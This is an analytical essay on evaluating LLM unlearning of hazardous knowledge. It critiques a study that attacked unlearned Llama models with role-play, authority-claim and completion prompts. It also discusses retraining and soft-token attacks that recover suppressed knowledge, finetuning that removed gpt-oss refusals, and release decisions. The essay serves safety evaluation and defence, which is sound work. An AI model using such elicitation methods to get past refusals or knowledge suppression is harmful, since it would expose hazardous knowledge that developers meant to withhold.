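Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately injected information by putting a passage containing the answer before each question, and the filtered models did well. An evaluator can use this method to check that a model that lacks the knowledge still understands the questions.

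### A worked case: eight attacks on two forgotten authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for applying these ideas. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, publicised its results on 30 November in a Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

They finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on all of TOFU and made it forget two authors, using four methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains a model to prefer plausible alternative answers. They then asked the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles of attack, including role-play, claims of authority and requests to complete a text. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised the ones that failed, as in REBEL. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each response contained, from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.2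 as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leak rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

Forget quality is the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a reference model, so 0.999 means the test found essentially no difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good results on standard measures don't show that a model can resist attack.

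### Why forget quality depends on the number of questions

The forget-quality column is weaker evidence than it appears. The test compares the share of each model's questions whose truth ratio falls below a given value, and finds the value where the two shares differ most. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 40 questions per model, it drops below 0.05 only when the gap exceeds roughly 30 percentage points.

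Forget quality is a p-value, so the same gap scores much worse when the test has more questions. A gap of 12.5 points gives a forget quality of 0.92 with 40 questions and about 0.004 with 400.

This changes how to read another result in the paper. Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that change the prompt and not the weights. One of them, SPUL, had a forget quality of 0.266 when forgetting two authors and 0.001 when forgetting twenty. They describe this as a collapse, and for that reason left both prompt-based methods out of the attacks. But these p-values imply that the gap between SPUL and the reference model was about 22 points for two authors (40 questions) and 14 points for twenty (400 questions), so by this measure SPUL had moved closer to the reference model.

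### The control that is missing

The leak rates have an upper reference point, the 87.5% for what the paper calls the "unprotected base model", but no lower one. The paper doesn't define this model, but it is presumably the version that had learned all of TOFU and not yet unlearned anything. If it were the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on TOFU, the attacks would be measuring something other than memory.

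Gupta and colleagues report no attack on a model that never trained on the two authors, although they relied on such a model to compute forget quality. So nobody knows how often an ignorant model would "leak" under the same attacks with the same judge. If an ignorant model leaks at rate g, an unlearned model at rate u and the original at 87.5%, the share of the original's advantage that survived unlearning is

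(u − g) / (87.5% − g)

The conclusion depends heavily on g. The values of g here are hypothetical:

| Ignorant model's leak rate | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 96% |
| 20% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 95% |
| 40% | 69% | 73% | 74% | 93% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% | 56% | 88% |
| 70% | 16% | 27% | 30% | 82% |

If g is 20%, all four methods failed badly. If g is 70%, the attacks mostly measure guessing, and three of the four methods removed most of what the test can detect. RMU looks poor in every row.

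High values of g are plausible. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU experiments, a reference model seemed to leak most of the facts when given enough attempts. Gupta and colleagues' attack also retries after a failure, and a response needs to score only 0.2 out of 1 to count as a success.

In the showcase example, the SimNPO model stated that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. The answer matches the original word for word, but a model could guess the country from the surname, and Kuwait City is the obvious city to guess. Another leak in the audit was the statement that the same author is male, which his first name suggests.

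Other responses are much harder to explain by guessing. When asked how another author's parents had influenced his writing, the NPO model exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence from the forget set about his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. The AltPO model repeated a full sentence about Al-Kuwaiti winning the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Neither prompt contained the answer. Both models clearly kept some of the text, so a claim that they had lost all of it would be a false success. Without the control, the study can't establish how much they kept.

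### Checking the judge

To check the judge, one member of the team read ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and decided whether each revealed the answer. The person and the judge agreed on seven. If the ten had been a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true agreement rate between about 40% and 89%. But the team picked them to cover every method and attack, so that interval is only a rough guide.

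The judge raised two false alarms and missed one real leak. The worst error was on a question about the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The model's answer was an architect and a journalist, but the judge gave it 0.739, one of the highest scores in the audit.

Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by noting that its scores correlated strongly with word overlap (r = 0.924) over all 1,280 responses. This is weak support, because both measures can score the same wrong answer highly. In the florist example, the wrong answer has the same sentence structure as the right one and shares 11 of its 14 words, but gets both occupations wrong. In Dorna and colleagues' calibration, word overlap put about a fifth of model pairs in the wrong order.

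A different cut-off wouldn't have helped much. A response that revealed nothing scored 0.189, and one that clearly revealed the answer scored 0.190. Even the best cut-off, chosen after seeing the human's verdicts, would have matched them on only eight of the ten.

False alarms matter most for a model that has none of the hazardous knowledge. Of the four responses that the human judged harmless, the judge flagged two. If it flagged half of all wrong answers, a model that answered every question wrong would have a leak rate of 50%. Attacking a reference model would correct for this as well as for lucky guesses, because the same judge would score the reference model's answers and g would include any false alarms. The correction would be imperfect if the judge made different mistakes on different models, for example by scoring fluent wrong answers higher than garbled ones.

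### A low leak rate needs a control too

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any attack. Only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, which they present as a sign that translation recovers little. In this test, they measured leaks by word overlap alone, with a cut-off of 0.3.

The missing control here is the original model, which still has the knowledge. The paper doesn't report its results on the translated questions, so the test may be bad at detecting leaks in other languages. The results make that plausible. The test found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese for any method, as would be expected if the models answered in those languages and the program measured word overlap with English text. In German, the leak rate was exactly 10% for all four methods, although they had behaved differently under attack. If the original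 model also scored near 3% on the translated questions, the low rate would not be evidence of whether unlearning worked.

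## What do the two errors do to a safety claim?

An evaluator who misjudges whether a model has forgotten one of TOFU's invented authors harms nobody. But a developer may act on a verdict about virology or cyberattacks, and the harm from a mistake then depends on which of the two errors it is and how the developer deploys the model.

### Acting on a false success

The most serious mistake is to publish the weights of a model that still has the knowledge. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in a July 2026 company statement that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and that it is very hard to put guardrails on released models or monitor their use. If someone later finds a better way to recover the knowledge, the developer can fix only its own copy.

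A company that keeps its weights private can make a less visible mistake. Filters that block virology questions annoy students and doctors, so the company may relax them once it believes the model no longer knows any dangerous virology. If the unlearning only suppressed that knowledge, the company has weakened the filters that helped keep users from recovering it.

A false success can also undermine a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to help anyone build a weapon, so it hardly matters who uses it or how. That argument fails if the knowledge is still there. A developer who knows that the knowledge is only suppressed has to make a different case, with evidence of how hard the suppression is to undo and what other safeguards would stop an attacker.

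OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss show how a low score can mislead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version meant for release scored zero on a biosecurity test with long written answers because it refused to answer. After further training removed the refusals and made it better at biology, it scored above the human experts. Nobody mistook the zero for ignorance, because OpenAI had used refusal training and not unlearning, but that mistake is much easier to make with a model that has been through unlearning.

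### Acting on a false failure

False failures attract less attention because nothing visibly goes wrong. A company drops a layer of protection that was working, or withholds a model it could safely have released. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers, who pay only for the computing needed to run them. Withholding such a model denies people those benefits.

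These errors can also misdirect research. If a reviewer hadn't asked Deeb and Roger about duplicate names among their invented people, other researchers might have given up on two unlearning methods for the wrong reason.

Even a correct verdict of failure can mislead a developer who applies it to the wrong deployment. In Che and colleagues' tests, RMU resisted prompts much better than tampering. Its weakness against tampering is a good reason not to rely on it for open weights, but not to drop it from a chat service whose users can't modify the weights.

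### Who holds the weights

In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a use for unlearning that suits closed models. A company would serve the unlearned model to everyday users and keep the unrestricted base model for people it had approved, such as security professionals and virology researchers. They saw this as part of a larger solution that would also include measures outside AI, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA.

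Under this arrangement, suppression may be enough because users can only send prompts. The company can read those prompts, limit how many each person sends, and close the account of someone who keeps rewording the same dangerous question. If a user still extracts the suppressed knowledge, the company can change the model or add a filter.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to a model from safeguards in the system around it, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Those safeguards don't work once the weights are public, because whoever downloads the model would have to add the filter, and an attacker has no reason to.

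Shankar and colleagues think suppression is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, because the people trying to extract it usually have only a chat window. They require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, because the attackers range from chat users to people with full access to the model. But a developer who keeps the weights private and secure faces only some of these attackers.

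An early version of Li and colleagues' paper described CUT, a forerunner of RMU. Simple probes could extract almost nothing from the unlearned models, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues restored most of the score an RMU model had lost by finetuning it on ten samples of ordinary biology. Such overconfidence does limited harm in a chat service that doesn't offer finetuning, because users can't retrain the model. But a developer who had published weights because of those probe results could not have undone the mistake.

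### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer has tried to unlearn hazardous biology from a model. Such attempts often fail, so the developer starts with a 30% belief that this one removed the knowledge. It then runs a relearning test that wrongly passes 10% of models that still have the knowledge and wrongly fails 20% of models that have lost it. Out of 1,000 models in this position, the test would sort them as follows:

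| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Knowledge still there | 70 | 630 | 700 |

Of the 310 models that pass, 240 have lost the knowledge, so a pass should raise the developer's belief in removal from 30% to 77%. A fail should lower it to 60/690, or about 9%. This is Bayes' rule, which for a pass reads

P(removed | pass) = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

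where p is the initial belief, a is the rate of false success and b is the rate of false failure.

Is 77% enough to publish the weights? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let S be the cost of releasing a model that still has the knowledge, and F the cost of withholding one that has lost it. For simplicity, count correct decisions as free. If q is the developer's belief in removal after the test, then

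expected cost of releasing = (1 − q) × S

expected cost of withholding = q × F

Releasing is the cheaper choice when

q > S / (S + F)

If a false success is 20 times as bad as a false failure, the threshold for release is 20/21, or about 95%. The developer's 77% is well below that, and would justify release only if a false success were less than about 3.4 times as bad as a false failure.

To raise its confidence that the knowledge is gone from 30% to 95%, the developer needs a much better test. The odds of removal have to rise from 3:7 to 19:1, so a pass must multiply them by about 44.3. If the test still wrongly fails 20% of models that have lost the knowledge, it correctly passes the other 80%, so it can wrongly pass at most 0.8/44.3, or about 1.8%, of models that still have it.

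An error rate that low is hard to demonstrate. An evaluator who wanted 95% confidence in it would have to run the test on 174 models known to have the knowledge and catch every one. The requirement grows quickly with the cost of a false success:

| Cost of false success relative to false failure | Belief in removal needed | Highest acceptable false-success rate | Knowledgeable models to catch without a miss |
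|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 34% | 8 |
| 5 times | 83% | 6.9% | 43 |
| 20 times | 95% | 1.7% | 174 |
| 100 times | 99% | 0.34% | 873 |

Even a perfect record on the 30 knowledgeable models in Dorna and colleagues' calibration wouldn't meet the standard in the third row.

### Why a second test may add little

If a model also passed a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors were independent, the probability that the knowledge was removed would rise to 96.5%, just over the threshold.

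Different tests probably don't fail independently. A model that can't answer biology questions at all will pass a prompt attack, a repeated-sampling test and a translated benchmark, all for the same reason. Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef made every retraining run break down, so trying more learning rates didn't help either. Suppose half of the models that keep the knowledge but pass the first test also pass the second, instead of one in ten. Passing both then leaves the belief that the knowledge is gone at about 85%, and the developer should still withhold the weights.

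A second test is more useful if it can catch what the first one misses. After a relearning test, for example, testing the model on safe biology questions may reveal more than another round of retraining, because these questions can show that the model passed only because it was broken.

### How deployment changes the threshold

Now suppose the developer serves the same model through a monitored interface, and the monitoring stops nine out of ten attempts to extract the knowledge. If harm falls in proportion, a false success is only twice as bad as a false failure, and the threshold drops to 67%. The developer's 77% is now enough, even though the test hasn't changed.

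This works only if the monitoring that justified the weaker test stays in place. If the developer switches it off because the model passed, a false success is again 20 times as bad as a false failure, and 77% is again too low.

Nobody can measure precisely how much worse a false success is than a false failure. The harm from a weapon could be enormous, while the chance that one model makes the difference may be tiny, and the benefits of releasing a model are spread over many users. But anyone who decides to release a model implicitly assumes some ratio between the two errors. A developer who publishes weights at 77% is acting as if a false success were at most 3.4 times as bad as a false failure, and would have to defend that figure.

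### Removing knowledge doesn't make a model harmless

Even when a test correctly finds that a model lacks some hazardous knowledge, the model may still be able to help someone do the related harm. A safety case has to show separately that it can't, and the example leaves out that step.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model will often still have a hazardous capability after the targeted knowledge is removed. Knowledge may consist of fairly separate facts, but a capability comes from combining many of them, so a model might rebuild a security exploit from the basic programming concepts it has kept. They think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove, and much less promising for controlling capabilities. They conclude that unlearning can be only "one component in a broader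 safety framework".

Much of that paper is argument rather than experiment. For instance, Barez and colleagues suggest that a model might respond to unlearning by developing new synthesis routes that are harder to detect, but they give no experimental evidence that any model has done so. Their general worry about recombination has better support, at least for ordinary facts. Shah and colleagues recovered unlearned facts of this kind through chains of related facts.

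Bogen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing removal from suppression, neither of which guarantees the other. Removal can fail to suppress knowledge, for example, because a model that never saw a document may still work out its contents.

Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw something that closely resembles the character. It had learned from people's own photographs, some of which showed Mickey. The example is partly about generalisation and partly about the difficulty of finding every relevant item in the data. Both problems affect hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and that removing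 all of high-school chemistry would be absurd.

Users can also supply what the model lacks. Someone may already have a dangerous recipe and want help only with the steps they don't understand. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model with web browsing can find such passages itself, and Wallace and colleagues note that browsing substantially improves results on biology risk evaluations. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't help cause harm therefore has to test it with the tools and documents that users will have.

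Successful removal also has drawbacks, but the formula treated correct decisions as having none. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. A filter needs some knowledge of the topic it blocks, so a company that removed that knowledge from all its models could make its own filters worse. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry in their experiments because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

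### What OpenAI relied on for an open-weight release

OpenAI's argument for publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 didn't depend on unlearning. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI assessed whether an attacker could finetune the larger model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

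To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues played the attacker. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which rewards a model for good results, to improve gpt-oss at biology with a web browser and at hacking exercises in a terminal. The retraining attacks in Che and colleagues' study, by comparison, took at most 16 steps.

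The biology training data included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. In a test for leftover knowledge, this would clearly be information injection. It was legitimate here because the researchers wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model, and an attacker can teach it new facts. They measured the result on other benchmarks. The decision did not depend on whether the knowledge was already in the weights or came from the finetuning.

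On OpenAI's own biology tests, the finetuned model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one benchmark and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the "High" level, and an internal safety group that reviewed the work concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach "High" either. Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and say that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

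The comparison with other open models was cautious in that it probably overstated the risk added by gpt-oss. The researchers finetuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the other models could become. But if developers judge each release only by the risk it adds, a series of slightly more capable models can each seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the text in several biology datasets. The halving seems to have achieved little. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way, performed about as well on biology once both models had been trained not to refuse. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering, since they removed nearly all the relevant documents, while OpenAI kept about half of the text in those datasets.

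The case for releasing gpt-oss was therefore that the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, even in an attacker's hands. That argument gets weaker as models improve. A developer who wanted to release a much stronger model would need another reason to think it safe, and the safety case would then depend much more on a claim that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

### Has anyone released a model because unlearning made it safe?

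None of these documents from OpenAI and Anthropic describes such a release. One may exist, since companies publish only part of their reasoning. Researchers have published unlearned models, including the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, but anyone could already download the original model, so public safety didn't depend on whether the unlearning had worked.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that companies currently limit access to dangerous capabilities by training models to refuse and by using classifiers to screen prompts and answers. It describes research with the company AE Studio on an alternative called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). GRAM isn't unlearning in the usual sense, because the developer has to build it in before training starts.

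GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, one module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but most or all of the learning goes into the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete for ordinary users and keep for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

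*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called GRAM, on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The model was also about as resistant as one trained on filtered data when it was finetuned to restore the knowledge, whereas a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered almost all of it under the same finetuning. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, which matters because no developer can label every document correctly.

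These results make GRAM a better candidate than ordinary unlearning for supporting a safety claim about open weights, but the evidence is early. The largest model had five billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task. Compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, larger models kept less of the forgotten subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

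### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

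Companies that sign the Code agree to standards for elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise the risk of missing a capability, and match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. Finetuning is among the examples.

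A low letter score on WMDP would be hard to defend as meeting that standard for an unlearned model with open weights, because the people who might misuse the model can retrain it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows methods below the state of the art when they can conclusively rule out systemic risk, but no evidence on unlearning suggests that a question-only test could do that. The Code also stresses the need to keep assessing whether safeguards work. With open weights, such a check could reveal a false success after release, but the developer couldn't fix the copies other people hold.

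Developers' own safety policies are also meant to prevent the same error. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities, and commitments to stop deployment if a dangerous capability appears before the right safeguards are ready.

This emphasis makes sense if a false success does far more harm than a false failure. But an evaluator who worries only about missing a capability may choose a test so aggressive that it supplies the answers. Suppose a harsher version of the test in the worked example wrongly passed only 1% of knowledgeable models, but wrongly failed 90% of those that had lost the knowledge. A pass would be only slightly more convincing than in the milder test, multiplying the odds of removal by 10 instead of 8. A fail would lower the developer's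 belief in removal only from 30% to 28%, yet the developer would hold back nine out of ten safe models.

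## What should an evaluator do and report?

Official guidance covers little of what an evaluator of unlearning needs. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results. An evaluator therefore has to base a procedure on the mistakes researchers have already found. The nine steps below are such a procedure, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

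### The procedure

1. State the claim and the threat model. Write down which knowledge the model should have lost, who might try to recover it, and with what access and budget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses a distinction that helps here, between "untraining", which removes the influence of particular documents, and "unlearning", which removes a whole concept or behaviour. A vague claim invites both errors.

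2. Fix the test plan before seeing any results. It should list the attacks, budgets, questions and scoring rules, and the scores that will count as a pass. An evaluator who decides these later can stop at the first reassuring result, which risks a false success, or keep attacking until something works, which risks a false failure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests. It covers which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong.

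3. Score the answers in several formats, including letters, the text of the options and free writing, and draw more than one sample. This mainly prevents false success, since a model that can't pick the right letter may still be able to write the answer.

4. Hold out independent facts. Nothing used to train or tune an attack should reveal the answer to a scoring question, even indirectly. This is the main protection against a false failure caused by information injection. Developers can use it on their own work too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests a new unlearning method with Deeb and Roger's split, retraining on one part of the forget set and scoring the other.

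5. Sweep the training settings and seeds. Try learning rates from gentle to aggressive and text in more than one format, then report the best run as well as the average. Otherwise a badly trained attack can produce a false success, as it did for TAR.

6. Run both kinds of control. If an attack also raises the score of a model that never had the knowledge, blaming the whole rise on leftover knowledge would be a false failure. If the test can't detect knowledge in a model known to have it, a low score may be a false success. The second control should include a model that hides its knowledge, because the original model is too easy to catch.

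7. Test safe knowledge close to the target, to avoid a false success from a model that can no longer answer. *TRIAGE* shows why unrelated text isn't enough. After RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of the weights' sensitivity to a text shifted by 7.05% for the forget set, 6.04% for safe text from the same fields and 0.24% for Wikipedia articles. Judged by the Wikipedia articles alone, the edit would look almost perfectly targeted. To compare methods fairly, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* first restores each model's performance on non-target material. An evaluator who does this has to repeat the forgetting tests afterwards, because the repair may bring the forgotten answers back.

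8. Audit the judge by hand. Someone who can't see the judge's scores, or which model wrote each answer, should read a random sample from every model, including the controls. A judge that misses correct paraphrases causes false successes, and one that rewards similar-sounding wrong answers causes false failures. If the reader and the judge agree on 90 of 100 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

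9. Have outsiders repeat the work with their own code and attacks. They can catch false successes that come from the developer's software and false failures that come from flawed questions. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and printing its statement in the report.

Outsiders can also check the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on frontier models against the STREAM checklist. A complete report can still describe a bad test, though, and McCaslin and colleagues say their standard, STREAM, covers only the quality of the reporting.

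### Two principles and an injection budget

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for evaluations. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, whether through the prompt or the weights. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should reflect the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing.

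Feng and colleagues' experiments don't show that a test following both principles will give the right verdict, and they acknowledge that they tried only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks. The first principle also can't be absolute, since any retraining adds some information.

The first of their three recommendations is to declare an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add. They suggest estimating it by counting bits or by measuring how much retraining helps on questions it shouldn't affect, but call both measures heuristic.

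An attack's size in bits is only an upper limit on the information it could carry. An evaluator should also report how many answers the attacker saw while building the attack, and how much the finished attack raises the score of a model that lacks the knowledge. For Łucki and colleagues' prefix, the capacity was about 1,500 bits and the search used six questions, but the effect on a model that lacks the knowledge is missing. For retraining, that figure matters most, because even a small LoRA update can hold far more than the answers to a benchmark.

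Second, an evaluator should report a table of leakage across formats, testing the same knowledge as option letters, option text and written answers. Feng and colleagues argue that a model hasn't truly unlearned information if it can still produce it in another format. The table also needs a column for a model that never had the knowledge, because correct guesses can be mistaken for leakage.

### Memorisation as a one-sided check

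The third recommendation is to use memorisation tests as an extra check. Feng and colleagues use the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ratio and counts a text as memorised if its ratio is above 1.

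A positive result is informative because a short prompt has little room to contain a long text, which means the model must supply much of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random strings, or for news sentences published after the models' training. But with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

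The random strings are a weaker check than the news sentences, because it was almost certain in advance that no shorter prompt would be found for any of the 100 strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n strings of n tokens but only about V^(n−1) shorter prompts. Each prompt has one output under greedy decoding, so at most about one string in V can have a shorter prompt, and V is in the tens of thousands. Ordinary English is predictable, so the news sentences might have been compressible without memorisation.

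There are exceptions besides short, predictable answers. For example, a brief instruction to count to 1,000 produces a long text that the model needn't have memorised.

A high ratio can show that unlearning failed, but a low one is inconclusive. The search tries only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and may miss a shorter one, so the measured ratio can only understate the true ratio. A model can also know a fact without being able to recite a particular sentence about it.

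The check still helps detect false success. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on all of TOFU and then used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of it. After 16 steps, the model couldn't complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts could still make it produce a considerable share of them.

### When the precautions conflict

A stronger attack is less likely to miss hidden knowledge but more likely to supply the answer itself. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case. A soft token is a freely adjustable list of numbers that replaces a real token in the model's input. With tuned soft tokens, base, finetuned and unlearned models could all be made to produce the supposedly forgotten text. A single soft token could make a model output 150 random characters. Even with only 26 letters to choose from, that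 is about 700 bits, enough to encode the answers to 350 four-option questions.

The evaluator should increase the attack's strength in stages and run each stage on both the unlearned model and a model without the knowledge. Once the second model's score starts to rise, only the difference between the two models' scores can count as evidence of leftover knowledge. The evaluator should also report the unlearned model's full score as a measure of what a real attacker could achieve, since the attacker may not care where an answer came from.

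Taking the best of many attacks creates a different problem, because it rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses on 150 four-option questions, and an evaluator runs 20 attacks that only reshuffle its guesses. If the attacks' results are independent, the best one will score about 32% on average, even though the model knows none of the answers. With 1,273 questions, it will score about 27%. Counting a question as leaked whenever any attack gets it right inflates the score much more, as it did with repeated sampling.

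To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the best attack on one set of questions and score it once on another. This leaves fewer questions for scoring. Splitting the 150 questions in half raises the standard error for a guesser from 3.5 to 5 percentage points. Better statistics may recover some of that precision. In a 2026 report, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to test statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. It found that these statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. The study wasn't about unlearning, but small question sets make unlearning scores uncertain too.

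A fixed plan can also make the search for attacks less thorough. If someone thinks of a better attack halfway through and the evaluator leaves it out, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the knowledge was removed. The evaluator should run the attack, label it as unplanned, and confirm any recovery on fresh questions and on the controls.

### Can an evaluator audit the procedure instead?

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify unlearning by examining the finished model, and that an evaluator has to audit the procedure that produced it.

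Their argument relies on the fact that each training step changes the weights by an average over a batch of examples. If the change for a single example has variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so large batches tend to produce similar steps. A dishonest developer could edit the log of a training run, replacing every batch that included a document the model should have forgotten with a batch that omits it and produces almost the same step. The altered log would describe a plausible training run that never used the document but ended with the same weights.

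Thudi and colleagues use the term "forging" for showing that the same weights could have come from training with or without a document. When this is possible, neither the weights nor an ordinary training log can establish which happened. A credible claim of unlearning therefore needs a procedure known to remove the document's influence, and evidence that lets an outsider check that the developer followed it.

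They tried forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged steps differed from the originals by only about 0.000001. But Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that such errors are often orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise when computers repeat a genuine step. A verifier who recomputed the steps could therefore catch the forgery.

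In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, suitable replacement examples are extremely rare, so a forger would probably need odd-looking data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system with defences against two known forging attacks. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data. This work makes an audit of the procedure more credible, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can read a model's history from its weights.

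For hazardous knowledge, that history is only part of the question. Two models with identical weights are equally dangerous, however their developers trained them. A sound audit of data filtering can show which documents a model never read, but the model may have learned the same facts elsewhere. Even a perfect audit of RMU would show only that the developer ran it, and RMU does not guarantee removal. Ren and colleagues write that no theory currently guarantees removal from a large language model, and that no conclusive test can verify it.

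Tests measure what someone can get out of the model now. If a well-controlled test recovers held-out facts, it can refute a claim of removal even if the developer's records are perfect. But a failed attack shows only that this particular attack, with its budget, didn't recover the knowledge.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, combine the two approaches by testing the unlearning procedure itself. In each of many runs, they train a model on a random half of the candidate batches, unlearn that half, and then guess from the final model which batches it had seen. Guesses that beat chance put a lower limit on ε, which measures how far the unlearned model may differ from one never trained on the data. No outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other.

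Methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower limits. For methods without them, such as gradient ascent, the lower limit often exceeded 50, which would allow a factor of at least 5 × 10²¹. The test can refute a strong claim by finding a high limit, but it can't prove one, because a better guesser might raise a low limit. The experiments used small images and Shakespeare's text, and repeating a large language model's full training as many times as the test requires would be too expensive.

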